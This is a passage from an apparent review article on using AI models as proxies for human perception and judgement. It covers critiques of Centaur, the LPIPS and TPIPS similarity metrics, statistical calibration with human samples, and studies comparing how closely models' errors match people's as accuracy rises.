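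Orr and colleagues support this by considering what Centaur could learn. Serious theories of memory all rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling events more easily as time passes. Experiments could therefore prove these theories wrong by finding such results. They argue that Centaur could fit these impossible results as readily as real ones if they were in its training data. If so, its success with human data reveals little about what is distinctive of humans.

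Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants took different tests. Many of the original experiments used pictures and timed responses, whereas Centaur reads a written description. Nobody has tested whether people respond to the written versions as they did to the originals. Part of the match, or of any mismatch, could therefore come from the translation into text, which matters to anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants.

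Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding from human-level performance that a system works as people do. They examined the two-step task, which Centaur's developers had used to test the model on a new story and to compare it with brain activity. In the usual version, a participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. The participant then chooses one of two aliens, each of whom may have treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly during the session.

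Psychologists use this task to distinguish two strategies. Suppose a ship takes an unusual route to a planet where the participant finds treasure. A participant who repeats rewarded choices will choose the same ship again, while one who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Most people mix the two strategies, and Centaur reproduces the range of mixtures found in people.

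Da Pelo and colleagues let five general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, consult a file with information about the task and its rewards before answering. None of the five had Centaur's training on human choices. The researchers then estimated the probability each model gave to 300 choices people had made. The table compares these results with figures Centaur's developers published.

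| Model | Log-likelihood per choice | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | −0.51 | 60% |
| Five language models with retrieved information | −0.54 to −0.58 | 56% to 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | −0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without Centaur's fine-tuning | −0.63 | 53% |
| Coin flip | −0.69 | 50% |

If models that never trained on these experiments can come this close, a good fit is weak evidence that Centaur has captured how people decide. But the comparison is loose, because Centaur's figure comes directly from its probabilities, while Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the other models' figures by asking each model the same question 150 times. Four of the five models were also significantly worse than Centaur by the researchers' own approximate test.

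A control experiment raises a larger doubt. When the researchers removed information about the current trial's reward from the retrieved material, the two retested models fell to −0.67 and −0.69, almost the level of a coin flip. The original material therefore seems to have included outcomes that participants could not have known when they chose. The general point about the ascription fallacy does not depend on the original experiment, but that experiment supports it less than the table suggests.

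Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur on how closely its design follows the mechanisms that psychologists think people use in this task. It scored 0.17 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for matching behaviour. For example, Centaur has the whole transcript available at every choice, whereas people can keep only three or four items in mind. The researchers also marked it down for having no explicit way to combine the ships' routes with the value of each planet. They inferred this from the type of network Centaur uses, so it may still have learned to do something equivalent.

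Centaur's developers also cited response times as evidence that it resembles people, who tend to take longer over choices the model is less certain of. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this follows from predicting the choices well, because people are slower when a choice is close, and a model that has learned how often people choose each option will also have learned which choices are close. The same explanation could apply to AligNet's correlation with response times, though the correlation is useful to a designer whether or not the model resembles people.

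### Does a proxy need the mechanism?

These arguments make a strong case against concluding from matching responses that a model works as people do. But someone who wants a proxy may not need that conclusion. Avitan and Golan accept that in some applications, such as devices that read brain signals to control a computer, accurate prediction is useful whatever mechanism produces it. Michael Tarr, in a reply to Bowers and colleagues, describes networks as only "proxy models" of vision and doubts that many people consider them more than that.

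Even the model recovery study is less worrying for a designer who wants to know which icon people will pick. The study shows that researchers may fail to find the right theory of perception, but the designer doesn't need that theory. If two fitted networks predict people's choices so similarly that millions of trials can't reliably separate them, the designer can use either one for pictures of that kind.

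The critics' best answer is that a model that matches human behaviour on some kinds of pictures may not match it on others. Past agreement is a reason to trust a new prediction only if whatever caused the agreement is still present. The digital clock predicts the mechanical one until the mechanical clock's spring runs down. To know when to stop relying on the prediction, someone would have to know about the spring, which they could not learn just by comparing the two displays. Similarly, the network that classified photographs by a telltale pixel would fail as soon as the pixel was gone, and nobody could foresee this from its past accuracy alone.

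Some evidence suggests that this happens with real networks. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs of familiar objects and images of unfamiliar, artificial ones. The networks matched the early visual areas well for familiar objects but not for unfamiliar ones, and did not match the later areas well for either. Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks predict well mainly when the test images resemble the training images.

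Some critics would go further and say that only a shared mechanism can justify trusting a proxy in new conditions. Centaur's results on the two-step task are evidence against this claim. The figures its developers published come from a version of the task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. On that version, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' model, which specifies a mechanism and used settings learned from the spaceship version. The critics can fairly reply that a new story leaves the logic of the task unchanged, and that the psychologists may have the mechanism wrong. But a user who insists on a mechanism needs the correct one, and nobody knows the correct mechanism for most of what designers want to know about perception.

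A shared mechanism would not guarantee agreement either. People presumably recognise silhouettes in much the same way, but the observers in Athreya and Malladi's data differed widely in how many they got right. A model could therefore work as people do in general and still mispredict a particular group of readers.

Success under many different conditions is also a reason to trust a proxy, but a weaker one, because it doesn't show which further changes in conditions would make the proxy fail. The controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues recommend can reveal some of these changes without a full theory of vision. A designer who learned from such an experiment that a network judges icons mainly by texture would know not to use it on plain line icons, even if it had done well on photographs.

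## The view that a proxy need only be checked for its task

People who take the practical view treat a proxy for human perception as a measuring instrument, and don't mind whether its inner workings resemble human vision. In the same way, someone who knows nothing about the spring inside a clock can rely on the clock by checking it against a better one every morning. The user of a proxy decides what it is for, compares its readings with people's responses on that task, corrects the readings if necessary, and checks again when the task changes.

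This view requires less of the model than the other positions do, but more of the user, who has to define the task precisely. The claim that a model "sees images as people do" is too vague to check, but a user can check whether it picks the same one of two compressed photographs as most online workers would, because that claim specifies the images, the question and the people.

### How LPIPS compares two images

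LPIPS, the best-studied instrument of this kind, scores how different two images look. Older scores compare pixels, or simple statistics of small patches, and they fail in simple cases such as blurring, which changes most pixels only slightly but which people notice at once. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, instead compared the activations that the two images produce inside an image-recognition network.

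Each layer of such a network divides the image into a grid and records how strongly each of its filters responds at every position. LPIPS passes both images through the network, rescales the list of responses at each position to length 1, and computes the distance:

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers [ average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (y − y₀)‖² ]

Here x is the original image and x₀ the distorted one, y and y₀ are their rescaled responses at one position, and w holds a weight for each filter. The symbol ⊙ means that each difference is multiplied by its own weight. Suppose a layer has two filters, and at some position their responses are (0.6, 0.8) for the original and (0.8, 0.6) for the distorted image. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If people hardly notice changes in what the second filter detects, its weight should be close to 0, and the contribution falls to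 about 0.04.

Human choices determine the weights. Online workers saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. A small additional network converts the two LPIPS distances into the probability that a person will pick one version over the other. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit about 300,000 choices. The standard version leaves the recognition network unchanged. With AlexNet, training fits only 1,152 weights, and about half end up at zero.

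Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on new photographs with the same kinds of distortion, and on the outputs of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour images or fill in missing video frames. Five people judged each item, and a score's credit for that item was the share of judges who agreed with it. The table compares versions of LPIPS built on AlexNet with SSIM, an older score that uses patch statistics.

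| Score | Same kinds of distortion | Outputs of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| AlexNet, no human data | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet, weights fitted to human choices | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet, whole network fitted to human choices | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Another person, as published | 82.6% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement over SSIM came from using a trained network at all. A network with random weights scored only 70.6% on the distortions. The best version of LPIPS, a fully fitted VGG network, reached 81.4%, just below the human score of about 83%.

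### What the 83% means

Zhang and colleagues calculate human agreement as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the fraction of the five people who choose one version. For a vote of four to one, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of people agree, or 60%. The formula's result is too high because a fifth of its comparisons match a person with themselves.

Removing these comparisons lowers the published 82.6% to (0.826 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 78%, and the 69.5% for real programs to about 62%. By this calculation, even the version with only its weights fitted predicts a person's choice about as well as another person's choice does. The apparent shortfall on real programs also disappears, because people barely agree with one another about those programs.

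A score that always matched the majority choice would exceed the 83% that Chang Ortega and colleagues use as an upper limit. In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026), the limits for the two groups of distortions average about 87%. LPIPS therefore still has some room for improvement, although this limit is also slightly too high, because five votes produce a majority even when people in general are evenly split.

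### Good for one job, worse for the next

With all three networks that Zhang and colleagues tried, fitting the whole network to human choices instead of only the weights improved results on the distortions used in training but made them slightly worse on real programs. The differences were a point or less, but they illustrate why advocates of the practical view insist on a stated use, because a proxy can improve at one task without improving at a closely related one.

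The problem grows when the task changes. Zhao and colleagues fitted a model to the choices that LPIPS learned from, and it transferred with almost no loss to another set of distorted images. It did much worse on NIGHTS, a set of generated pictures that differ in content and layout rather than in blur or noise. One possible reason is that fewer than ten dimensions were usually enough to account for judgements of distortion, while judgements about NIGHTS needed up to 96. Features from the part of their network that corresponds to IT, the brain's object-recognition area, also greatly improved predictions for NIGHTS but slightly worsened them for distortions.

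LPIPS matches human judgements on about 75% of NIGHTS items. DreamSim, a 2023 metric trained on judgements of that kind, matches them on about 96%. On the distortions and program outputs from the LPIPS study, DreamSim's rate is only two percentage points higher.

Other researchers have found the limits of LPIPS by checking it on their own material. *GigaBench* (2026) used it to compare methods of enlarging extremely large images. LPIPS ranked the families of methods in the same order as a simple pixel-by-pixel error, and did not rank the family that people preferred first. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of programs that disguise faces, found no detectable relation between LPIPS and how natural people thought the faces looked. The paper kept LPIPS but described it as a measure of artefacts and fidelity, not of naturalness. On the practical view this was the right response,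 since the check changed what the paper claimed for the score.

Checks also become outdated as technology improves. Many measures match people's judgments well for obvious compression damage but poorly for subtle damage, which matters more now that compression is better. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, prepared 9,618 compressed images in steps of about a fifth of a just-noticeable difference and scored them with 36 measures. The results differed more between measures as the steps became smaller, and they differed particularly for compression methods that use neural networks. The measures can't all be right, but the dataset can't show which are because it doesn't yet include human ratings.

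### Asking in what respect two images are alike

A single score cannot measure every kind of similarity. Zhang and colleagues asked in 2018 whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. Several of them returned to the problem in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026). They collected about a million odd-one-out judgements in which people compared three images in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on these judgements to produce TPIPS, a score for similarity in whichever respect a written prompt names.

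On new images, LPIPS matched a randomly chosen person's answer 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Neither model can take into account the respect in which people were asked to compare the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can, reached 58.4% without special training, and TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the published human figure of 67.5%. That figure comes from the same kind of formula, applied to about five votes per item, so two people probably agree only about 59% of the time. If so, Gemini predicted a person's answer about as well as another person would, and TPIPS did better.

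TPIPS does not fully separate one kind of similarity from another. When prompted to compare only the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also takes much more computation to run than LPIPS, which is one reason to keep the older score for tasks where it has passed a check.

Researchers can run a small experiment to choose between scores. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) did this to find a score for judging artificial textures. It assumed that people would find two pieces of a real texture more alike than a real piece and an imitation, and tested which score most consistently matched that assumption. DreamSim did better than LPIPS and DISTS, another learned score. The test required no new human data, but it is only as reliable as that assumption.

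### Repeating a human study

Researchers can also check a proxy by using it to repeat an experiment already done with human participants. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) did this with TRIBE V2, a Meta model that predicts brain activity. Meta trained it on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people who were watching, listening or reading.

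The original study, by Walden and colleagues, scanned people while they answered questions about bubble charts, which show each observation as a separate mark, and three-dimensional surface charts, which show the data as a landscape. It reported which brain regions responded more strongly to each type of chart. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned the original charts into three-second silent videos, since TRIBE V2 takes video as input, and subtracted the predicted response to each bubble chart from the predicted response to the matching surface chart.

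The model predicted the right direction for 11 of the 14 differences reported on the brain's outer surface (7 of 9 with colour charts and 4 of 5 with grey ones). Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time. But neighbouring regions tend to respond together, and the two experiments used similar charts, so there were fewer than 14 independent tests.

The agreement was mainly in visual areas. Predicted differences in frontal areas were often close to zero, perhaps because the model saw only the charts and not the questions people had to answer. The missing questions can't easily explain the mismatch in the left superior parietal lobule, an area associated with spatial processing, where people responded more to bubble charts and the model predicted the opposite in both experiments.

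Nasirzadeh Orang and While suggest using the model as a supplement when comparing the perceptual effects of designs, and warn that a match in the direction of an effect is not evidence about its size. Their test covered only regions where people had shown a difference, so it couldn't show whether the model predicts differences where people show none.

A proxy that reproduces real effects may also produce effects that people don't show, which can be a serious weakness. Hullman and colleagues discuss a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who looked only at the successes would conclude that the models could detect real effects,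 when in fact they often produced significant results whether or not people had.

Checking language models against published studies poses a further problem, because the results may be in the models' training data. Of 53 comparisons between language models and people in one review, only one tested the models on new scenarios and compared their predictions with people's.

Even a model that is accurate on new material can mislead someone comparing two designs. Suppose readers understand 80% of blue charts and 80% of red ones, and a model predicts 83% for blue and 77% for red. Its average is exactly right and each prediction is off by only three points, but together they show a six-point advantage for blue that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet the estimated effect was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence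 intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for research that needs a dependable answer. The researcher collects model responses to many items and human responses to a few of them, then corrects the model's average by the average difference between the human and model responses on the shared items.

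Suppose a publisher has 10,000 charts and wants to know in how many a reader can tell two lines apart. A model answers yes for 70% of them. The publisher picks 200 charts at random and shows each to one reader. The readers answer yes for 62%, while the model answers yes for 69% of the same 200. The model therefore seems to be 0.07 too high, and the publisher subtracts this from its overall average:

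corrected estimate = 0.70 − (0.69 − 0.62) = 0.63

The 200 readers alone would have given 0.62, so the estimate has hardly moved. The benefit is in its precision. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is for the readers alone:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

The corrected estimate depends on the readers only through the differences between their answers and the model's. Suppose these differences have a variance of 0.10, which for yes-or-no answers means that the model and the reader disagree on about one chart in ten. The model's average over 10,000 charts adds a little uncertainty of its own:

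√(0.10 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000) ≈ 0.023

The publisher would need about 450 readers to get this precision without the model.

A constant error does no harm here, because the correction removes it completely. If a model rated every chart exactly one point too high on a seven-point scale, the differences between its ratings and people's would have no variance. A model that was right on average but erratic on individual charts would be much less useful, even though it would look better in a comparison of averages.

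If the model's answers had nothing to do with the readers', the variance of the differences would be about 0.45 and the standard error would rise to 0.048, worse than using the readers alone. A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this by applying only part of the correction:

estimate = 0.62 − λ × (0.69 − 0.70)

With λ = 1, this gives the same 0.63 as before, and with λ = 0 it gives the readers' own average. The method sets λ to minimize the standard error. If the model is useless, λ ends up near 0, so with a reasonably large sample the publisher's estimate is about as precise as it would be without the model.

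When the model covers far more items than people do, and λ is well chosen, n human answers combined with the model's are about as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 human answers are equivalent to about 267. With 0.2, the average correlation Peng and colleagues found between digital twins and the people they imitated, 200 answers are equivalent to only about 208.

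Gains in practice have been closer to the second case. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a language model, and the result was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. A study of two large social surveys found gains of up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the fact that people may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no model can predict. They expect larger gains in labelling text or images, where people agree more. That should include many perceptual tasks, though perhaps not judging the program outputs in the LPIPS study, on which people agreed little.

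### What the correction assumes

Above all, the checked items must be a random sample of the items of interest. If the publisher checked the 200 simplest charts and the model was only 0.01 too high on those, the corrected estimate would be 0.69, which would be far off despite its small standard error. The publisher may check more of the difficult charts, but must know each chart's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. The choice of readers matters as much as the choice of charts, because a correction based on online workers may not hold for elderly subscribers.

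The 200 charts must also play no part in building the model. If the publisher tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best matches readers' answers on those charts, the match will overstate how well the model does on the other 9,800. The publisher needs separate charts for choosing the prompt. If a designer later alters charts to raise the scores the model gives them, the original sample no longer represents the altered charts.

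When these conditions hold, the correction doesn't require a theory of how people see or how the model processes what it is shown. It works even if the model has memorised published studies or works nothing like human vision. This is the practical view's best answer to the sceptics, who argue that past agreement between a model and people cannot justify trusting the model in new conditions. The publisher takes its human sample from the new conditions, so it doesn't rely on past agreement.

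A model's success rate in reproducing earlier studies can't be used to estimate how wrong it will be on a new question, because those studies aren't a random sample of the questions it will face next. Hullman and colleagues show that simply substituting a model for people requires its errors to leave the quantity of interest unchanged, and a researcher who could be sure of that would have little need for the model.

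However, the correction does less than many users want. It gives a better estimate of how many of the 10,000 charts cause trouble, but doesn't identify them. It also offers little to a designer with a single new chart. With no large collection to sample from, the designer would have to show that chart to people, which is the study they hoped to avoid.

A designer can use an uncorrected model to choose which of thirty drafts to test on people. Hullman and colleagues consider this exploratory use less risky because people make the final judgment on the drafts the model selects. But people never see the drafts it rejects, so a good design that the model misjudges would be lost without anyone noticing. Adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the human test would show how often that happens.

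## Do more accurate models err more like people?

On present evidence, accuracy helps to tell poor models from decent ones but is little use for choosing among good ones. It would be a convenient guide to human-likeness, because developers routinely publish it but seldom publish how closely their models' errors match people's. If more accurate models err more like people, a designer who needs a proxy can simply take the most accurate one. But that rule should fail at some point if ordinary training misses part of human perception, as researchers who train models on human judgements argue.

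### Forty-five models on four tasks

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on tasks for which other researchers had published human data. The models named the object in each of 80 silhouettes, picked the odd one out of three coloured marks (120 triplets) or three photographed objects (500 triplets), and counted the colours in 40 scatterplots. Fifteen of the models were vision networks that do not answer in words, seven were small open vision-language models, and 23 were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

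The researchers could compare accuracy with error consistency (κ) only on the silhouettes, the one task with both correct labels and published answers from individual people. The ten observers were right 71.9% of the time, and κ between two of them averaged 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four of those (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) reached a κ of 0.489. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

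Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones erred somewhat more like people, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and κ. The paper's title, *More Accurate, Less Human*, suggests the opposite. Much of this correlation comes from the weakest models. BEiT and MAE, two networks that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, recognised fewer than 40% of the silhouettes and had κ values below 0.2. Among the 34 models that were more accurate than the observers, the correlation calculated from the published figures is close to zero.

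In that range, a model's accuracy does little to predict how closely its errors match people's. SigLIP recognised 84% of the silhouettes and had a κ of 0.365, while CLIP recognised 75% and had a κ of 0.453. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old open model slightly less accurate than the observers, had a κ of 0.452, well above the 0.329 of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised 81%.

With only 80 images, the exact order of the models is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589, but its margin of error included the human average. Its κ was also within the range for individual observers, whose agreement with the rest of the panel ran from 0.313 to 0.616. The best models therefore err about as much like people as other people do on this task, but other models with similar accuracy do not.

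A model's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. GPT-5.4 was one of the four models that reached the human score on silhouettes, but it matched people's choices on only 45% of the colour triplets. Always giving the same answer would have matched 35%, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini matched 75%.

The lowest of these correlations may make the problem look worse than it is. The counting task has no individual human answers, so its scores measure accuracy instead of agreement with people. With 40 scatterplots, the margin of error is also up to 15 percentage points. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini doesn't involve counting and is too large to be noise.

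### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The cap on κ when a model and a person differ in accuracy explains some of the low values. If a person gets 72% of the silhouettes right, a model that gets 75% right could reach a κ of about 0.92, while a model that gets 84% right could reach only about 0.66. SigLIP's maximum κ was therefore lower than CLIP's.

However, models of equal accuracy have the same cap on κ, and their κ values still differ. SigLIP 2 and Gemini 3 Flash each recognised 63 of the 80 silhouettes, but their κ values were 0.302 and 0.482. The formula can't cause that difference, so it must come from which images each model missed.

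Athreya and Malladi reject the arithmetic explanation more generally. They rewrite κ as

κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here m is 1 for each image the model gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, p is the share of people who get that image right, and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is large when the model succeeds on the images people find easy and fails on the ones they find hard. Accuracy is the average of m, so they argue that models with the same accuracy can have different covariances.

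That goes slightly too far, because a list of right and wrong answers can't vary much when most of them are right. κ can vary widely at 75% accuracy, less at 85% and hardly at all at 99%. As models approach perfect scores on a test, a low κ will become weaker evidence about how they process images.

Wolff and colleagues think the conflict between accuracy and human-likeness has a deeper cause than the formula. They hold that a machine that outperforms people must be using features that people don't use, so it should behave differently from them. That seems likely but not inevitable, since a model could use the same features and make fewer mistakes.

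The cause of a low κ may not matter to a designer. If a model correctly names an icon that most readers would misread, it won't flag the icon as a problem, whether it used different features from people or just used the same features more reliably.

### Judging distance from a single photograph

Another way to deal with the cap is to use a measure without one. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, did this for models that estimate distances in a single photograph. They had about 3,000 online participants judge the distance of marked points, 16 in each of 652 street scenes and 654 indoor scenes. They then ran 69 depth models on the same pictures. Developers had trained these models to match physical distances rather than human judgements.

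For each picture, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to fit the true distances as well as possible, so someone who judged everything to be twice as far away as it was would not be penalized. They then correlated the model's estimates with people's after removing whatever the true distances explained. This partial correlation is high if the model and people overestimate the distances to the same points. A model with small errors can score as high as one with large errors.

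People's errors were very consistent. When the researchers split the participants into two random halves, the similarity between the halves' errors was 0.94 for streets and 0.96 for rooms, after a standard correction for the smaller groups. Most models' errors correlated positively with people's, but every model's correlation was clearly lower than those figures.

The models whose errors were most like people's had middling accuracy, both outdoors and indoors. The most accurate models made errors that were similar to one another's but different from people's. Because these models differed in architecture and training, the similarity shows that their errors were not random. Some researchers expect all good models to converge, and these did on a small scale, but on something other than human perception. For example, people tended to judge points low in the picture as nearer than they were,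 and the models reproduced this bias only inconsistently.

Choosing a moderately accurate model would not be a safe rule either, because less accurate models varied much more in how well they matched people. At the level of accuracy where the indoor models differed most, the middle 60% spanned about 0.84 on the similarity scale, compared with 0.14 among the most accurate models. A designer who chooses the most accurate model therefore gets a fairly predictable but mediocre match with people, while a less accurate model could be much better or much worse.

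Testing candidate models on one kind of scene would not be enough either. Across models, similarity to people on street scenes had a correlation of only 0.28 with similarity on room scenes. Kubota and Fukiage also compared architectures and training strategies, and found none that consistently made models more human-like.

### Predicting the visual cortex

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at categorising objects also better predicted activity in the monkey inferotemporal (IT) cortex. The idea that more accurate models are more human-like owes much to this finding. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that the relationship had since reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs but looked at many different points in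 each, so the researchers could map which parts of a picture the neurons responded to.

The networks predicted the neurons' responses less well as their accuracy on ImageNet rose. A small network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. This may be because, in the maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and the surroundings that go with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

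The researchers then used Fel and colleagues' method to train six networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find informative. These networks predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than any of the others. Their architectures were ordinary, so the usual training seems to have been a larger problem for the other networks than their architecture. This favours the view that models need human data.

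Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar turning point in Brain-Score. Networks' predictions of IT improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. The image regions that networks relied on also became more similar to those people relied on, then less similar. Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge that, in recognition experiments, networks' patterns of errors had become more like people's as accuracy rose.

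The networks in both studies came from many developers and differed in architecture, data and training all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the size of the network and the number of training images, then fitted curves to the results:

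brain alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the computing used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. Brain alignment is the average score for predicting four visual areas, where 1 is the best possible score. Behavioural alignment measures whether a network confuses the same objects as people and monkeys. As C grows, the last term in each equation shrinks towards zero, so brain alignment levels off at 0.48 and behavioural alignment approaches 1.

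Models' behavioural alignment with people improves with scale, but extremely slowly. With an exponent of 0.06, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing. The fitted formula tends towards perfect alignment, but no one could reach it by scaling up. More training images helped more than larger networks did.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau in brain alignment, while Linsley and colleagues found a decline. Both may be right. Gokce and Schrimpf gave their networks more of the same kind of training, whereas the networks in the other studies reflected a decade of developers' changes to raise accuracy. More of the same training may eventually stop improving alignment, and some of the developers' changes may reduce it.

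In a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the analysis to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, including brain scans and electrical measurements from the scalp. Alignment levelled off in all of them, which supports the plateau. Architecture mattered when training data were scarce, but its effect shrank as the data grew. Further training on brain recordings brought moderate gains, which in most datasets kept growing with the number of recordings.

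Brain scores improved most when there were more recordings for fitting the mapping from a network to a brain. A brain score therefore depends heavily on the fitting as well as on the network. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, with the usual linear fit, the best models predict a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain does in almost every region. Such a test can no longer distinguish between good models, and some of the plateau in scores may come from the test.

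These brain scores wouldn't help a designer much in choosing a proxy. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, models' behaviour kept becoming more human-like after their brain alignment had stopped improving, so ranking models by brain alignment can't replace ranking them by behaviour.

### Classifying, generating and blurring

The way developers train a model might determine how much it resembles people, if accuracy doesn't. Much of the debate concerns generative training, in which a network learns what images look like instead of only how to label them. Imagen, one of the image generators that reached human levels of shape bias, also had the highest κ then reported on the model-vs-human benchmark. But Imagen differs from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training data too, and any of these could explain these results.

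Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective by using a kind of network that can both classify images and estimate how plausible they are. Like any classifier, it produces a score for each category. The differences between the scores determine the label, and their overall level indicates how plausible the image is. For example, if an image scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 98%. An image with scores of 2 and −2 also gets 98% for "cat". But the sum e⁵ + e¹ is about 151 and e² + e⁻² is about 7.5, so the network rates the first image as 20 times more plausible.

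Training can therefore push on the labels, the plausibility or both:

objective = α × (plausibility of real images) + (1 − α) × (correctness of labels)

At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. The researchers rescaled the plausibility term so that both terms had comparable influence. They trained networks at eleven values of α.

They then compared the networks with people on six tests: which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original, how glossy a surface looks, how people's labels for blurry pictures spread out, which altered photographs people misname, whether shape or texture determines how an object is classified, and which parts of a picture matter. The best value of α was intermediate on every test. It was about 0.3 for the important parts of a picture, 0.8 for the spread of labels, and 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the others.

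When Chang Ortega and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, pure classification predicted people's judgements of gloss better than pure generation did. An even mixture of the two did better than both networks from an earlier study by Storrs and colleagues. That study had found that a generative network predicted the judgements better than a classifier, which seemed to favour generative learning, but its two networks had different architectures.

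An intermediate value of α did best on all six tests, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nine of the eleven values were intermediate, so six winners picked at random would all be intermediate about 30% of the time. A network trained at α = 1 also never learns any labels, so it was bound to do badly on tests that require naming objects. It is more informative that pure classification never did best and that, on several tests, human-likeness rose and fell fairly smoothly as α changed. The best mixture depended on the test, so the experiment doesn't identify one that would suit every proxy.

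Wolff and colleagues have a simpler explanation for Imagen's success. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They shrank the pictures given to a large version of CLIP in the same way, without retraining it, and also tried blurring them instead.

| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
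| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP, input shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, input blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap in κ between CLIP and people. It also raised κ for almost all the other models the researchers tried, though too much blur lowered it again. When they used an optimisation procedure to find the best filter for matching people's errors, that filter also mainly removed fine detail. They used all the benchmark's images to find it, so its κ of 0.38 may be slightly too high.

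Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy by six percentage points to the human level, where the cap on κ disappears. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that κ rose because the new errors were mostly on images that people also got wrong, rather than from the lower accuracy alone. If CLIP had made the new errors on images chosen at random, its κ would have fallen to about 0.24, but it rose to 0.37.

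Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it imitates the eye. At the benchmark's short exposures, the visual system passes on coarse patterns much better than fine ones. The best blur closely matched measurements of human sensitivity to detail under those conditions. Without blur, CLIP received sharper images than people perceived. A designer can apply this by showing the model a chart at the size and sharpness at which readers will see it. The right amount of blur also depends on how long readers will look.

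The two explanations are compatible. Blurring accounts for Imagen's advantage over CLIP without any generative training, while the experiment with α shows that the objective can matter when everything else stays the same. Chang Ortega and colleagues found that networks relied more on overall shape and less on fine texture as α rose. Blurring and raising α may therefore both work by making a network depend on the coarse structure of a picture.

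### Questions that are easy for people

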